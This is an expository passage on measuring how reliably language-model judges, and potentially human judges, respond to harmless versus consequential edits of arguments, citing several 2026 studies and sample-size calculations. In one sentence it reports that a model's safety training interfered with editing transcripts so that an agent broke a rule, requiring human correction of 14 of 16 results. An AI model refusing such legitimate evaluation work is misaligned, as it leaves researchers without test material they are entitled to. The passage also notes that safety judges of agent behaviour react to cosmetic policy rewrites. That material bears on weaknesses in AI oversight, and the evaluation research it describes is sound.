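*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to arguments. Some of its tests paraphrase student argumentative essays, which four model judges then score from 1 to 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, matching the expected score on only four of the ten paraphrased essays (40%). The tests compare the judge's score with the expected score, not with its own earlier score, so an essay that it would have misjudged anyway also counts as a failure. The result therefore doesn't show how often paraphrasing changed the judge's scores. With only ten essays, the true match rate could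 also plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

Dev and colleagues also test longer and shorter versions, as well as changes to blank lines, spacing and indentation. The longer versions are supposed to add explanation while keeping the same facts, but in an argument an added explanation can be a new reason. The layout changes are the least likely to alter the argument, because they keep every word, yet judges did worst on the layout tests on most of their benchmarks.

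Checkers also disagree about how often a rewrite keeps its meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, four language researchers compared rewritten scientific claims against the originals, with the changed words highlighted. They found the meaning preserved in 81.8% of 391 judgments, but one saw a change in only 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%. A judge who changed verdict on a tenth of these claims might be fragile, or might have noticed some of the same changes in meaning as the strictest checker.

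### A judge who ignores every edit

A more basic problem is that a judge can pass an experiment made up entirely of harmless edits without reading the arguments. If she always says the drug works, no paraphrase will change her verdict, so the experimenter also needs edits that should change it.

The drug trial shows how the two kinds work together. The table gives the probability that each of two judges assigns to the drug working. One is the careful judge from the earlier example, who takes the size of the trial into account, and the other ignores every edit.

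| Version of S1 | Careful judge | Judge who ignores edits |
|---|---|---|
| A trial of 400 patients found lower pressure in the treated group. | 80% | 80% |
| In a trial of 400 patients, the treated group had lower pressure. | 80% | 80% |
| A trial of 20 patients found lower pressure in the treated group. | 31% | 80% |

The paraphrase in the second row can't distinguish the two judges. The third row can, although it changes only one number.

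In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven model judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Harmless edits changed features such as tone, clause order or formatting, while consequential edits made a claim cover more cases or stated its conclusion more firmly. Human annotators decided which edits ought to change the verdict. Models from three separate families wrote the edits, checked them and judged the claims, which guards against circularity.

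The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the consequential ones. The first number alone would make them look excellent. Averaging the two doesn't help much, because these judges average only about 63%, and a judge that never changed its verdict would still average 50% (100% on harmless edits and 0% on consequential ones). Chen and colleagues therefore report both numbers and compare judges only when they are about equally stable under harmless edits.

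Among consequential edits, the judges responded about 12 points more often when a claim covered more cases than when it only became firmer, and all seven showed a difference in that direction. In the drug argument, they would be more likely to notice a change from "patients over 60" to "all patients" than one from "may lower" to "lowers". Belem and colleagues found that language models asked for a paraphrase tend to make claims more certain. An experimenter who uses one model to write the paraphrases and another to screen them could therefore fail to catch claims that have become firmer.

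Chen and colleagues count any changed verdict after a consequential edit as a success, even if the judge moved the wrong way. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) counts the right and wrong directions separately. One small model wrote pairs of responses, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it, and another small model judged each response. Of 493 pairs, the verdicts differed in the intended direction in 186, differed in the opposite direction in 88, and were the same in 219. The judge responded to the difference in 56% of the pairs, which is higher than 31.9%, but almost a third of those responses were in the wrong direction. Both models are well behind current ones, so the rates themselves mean little now.

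A test with only consequential edits would fail in the opposite way, because a judge who changes her verdict after every edit would pass. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four model judges applied safety policies to the behavior of AI agents, and they reacted about as strongly to cosmetic rewrites of the policies as to real changes in what the policies required.

Good consequential edits take work to produce. In *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, Chen and Eger (2026) had language models alter the evidence behind real arguments, one factor at a time. The factors were the reliability of the source, the size of a risk or outcome, its probability, and how near it was in space and in time. To weaken a source, a model might replace a United Nations report with an anonymous tweet. These factors are useful for a debate experiment because we can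 predict which way a careful judge should move when each one changes.

Two students checked 100 items. On average they considered 98.5% valid, but said only 84.1% had changed in the intended direction. They agreed 75% of the time. In one case, one student considered Congress and the American Medical Association both credible sources, while the other thought the medical association more credible. If raters can't agree that an edit weakens the evidence, it isn't clearly a mistake for a judge to ignore it.

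Chen and Eger then had 295 people rate 1,176 pairs of an argument and its context. They judged how justified the argument's emotional appeal was, not whether its claim was true. When people cited an unreliable source as a reason for marking an appeal down, they rated how well its strength fitted the evidence at 2.69 out of 5 on average, lower than for any of the other four factors. But this compares different items, so it doesn't measure how far a person's rating falls when an experimenter weakens the source of one argument.

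Some consequential edits also need more repair than harmless ones. Dev and colleagues accepted all their machine-written paraphrases without changes. When they used a model to edit transcripts so that the agent violated a rule, people had to correct 14 of the 16 results, mainly because the model's safety training interfered. After the corrections, three of the four judges each gave the right verdict on 14 of the 16 transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 11.

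### What model judges can show about people

Apart from Chen and Eger's raters, every judge in these experiments was a language model, though people checked some of the edits. No published experiment appears to have had people judge a debate both in its original wording and after an edit that independent raters had first confirmed was small.

Each existing study of people lacks part of this. Liu and colleagues chose rewrites for how well they swayed model judges, and some of the emotional rewrites in Chen and Eger's earlier study left out evidence from the original arguments. Carro and colleagues tested whether debate makes people more accurate, not whether rewording changes their verdicts. They also told some of their model judges to adopt a prior belief and a demographic profile, but a model playing a person may not react to wording as that person would.

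The results from models are directly relevant to debates judged by a model, as in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues. For human judges, they show which failures to test for, such as flips that cancel out or a judge who misses stronger claims. They don't show how common those failures are in people, or whether the same edits cause them. For example, replacing "likely to be true" with "unlikely to be false" should affect people much more than models.

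Some of the methods also need to change for human judges. A model can judge the same item four times with no memory of the earlier attempts, but a person may remember her answers. It is safer to show the two versions to different people, though that takes many more of them. If about 80% of judges accept the original and 70% accept the edit, measuring that gap to within 5 points takes about 570 people per version. If judges give probabilities instead, 123 people per version give the same margin, with the standard deviation of 0.2 assumed earlier.

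Checking that people notice consequential edits takes far fewer participants because the expected effect is much larger. With the same standard deviation, a study with ten people per version would measure the drop from 80% to 31% to within about 18 points, which is enough to tell careful readers from people who ignore the size of the trial.
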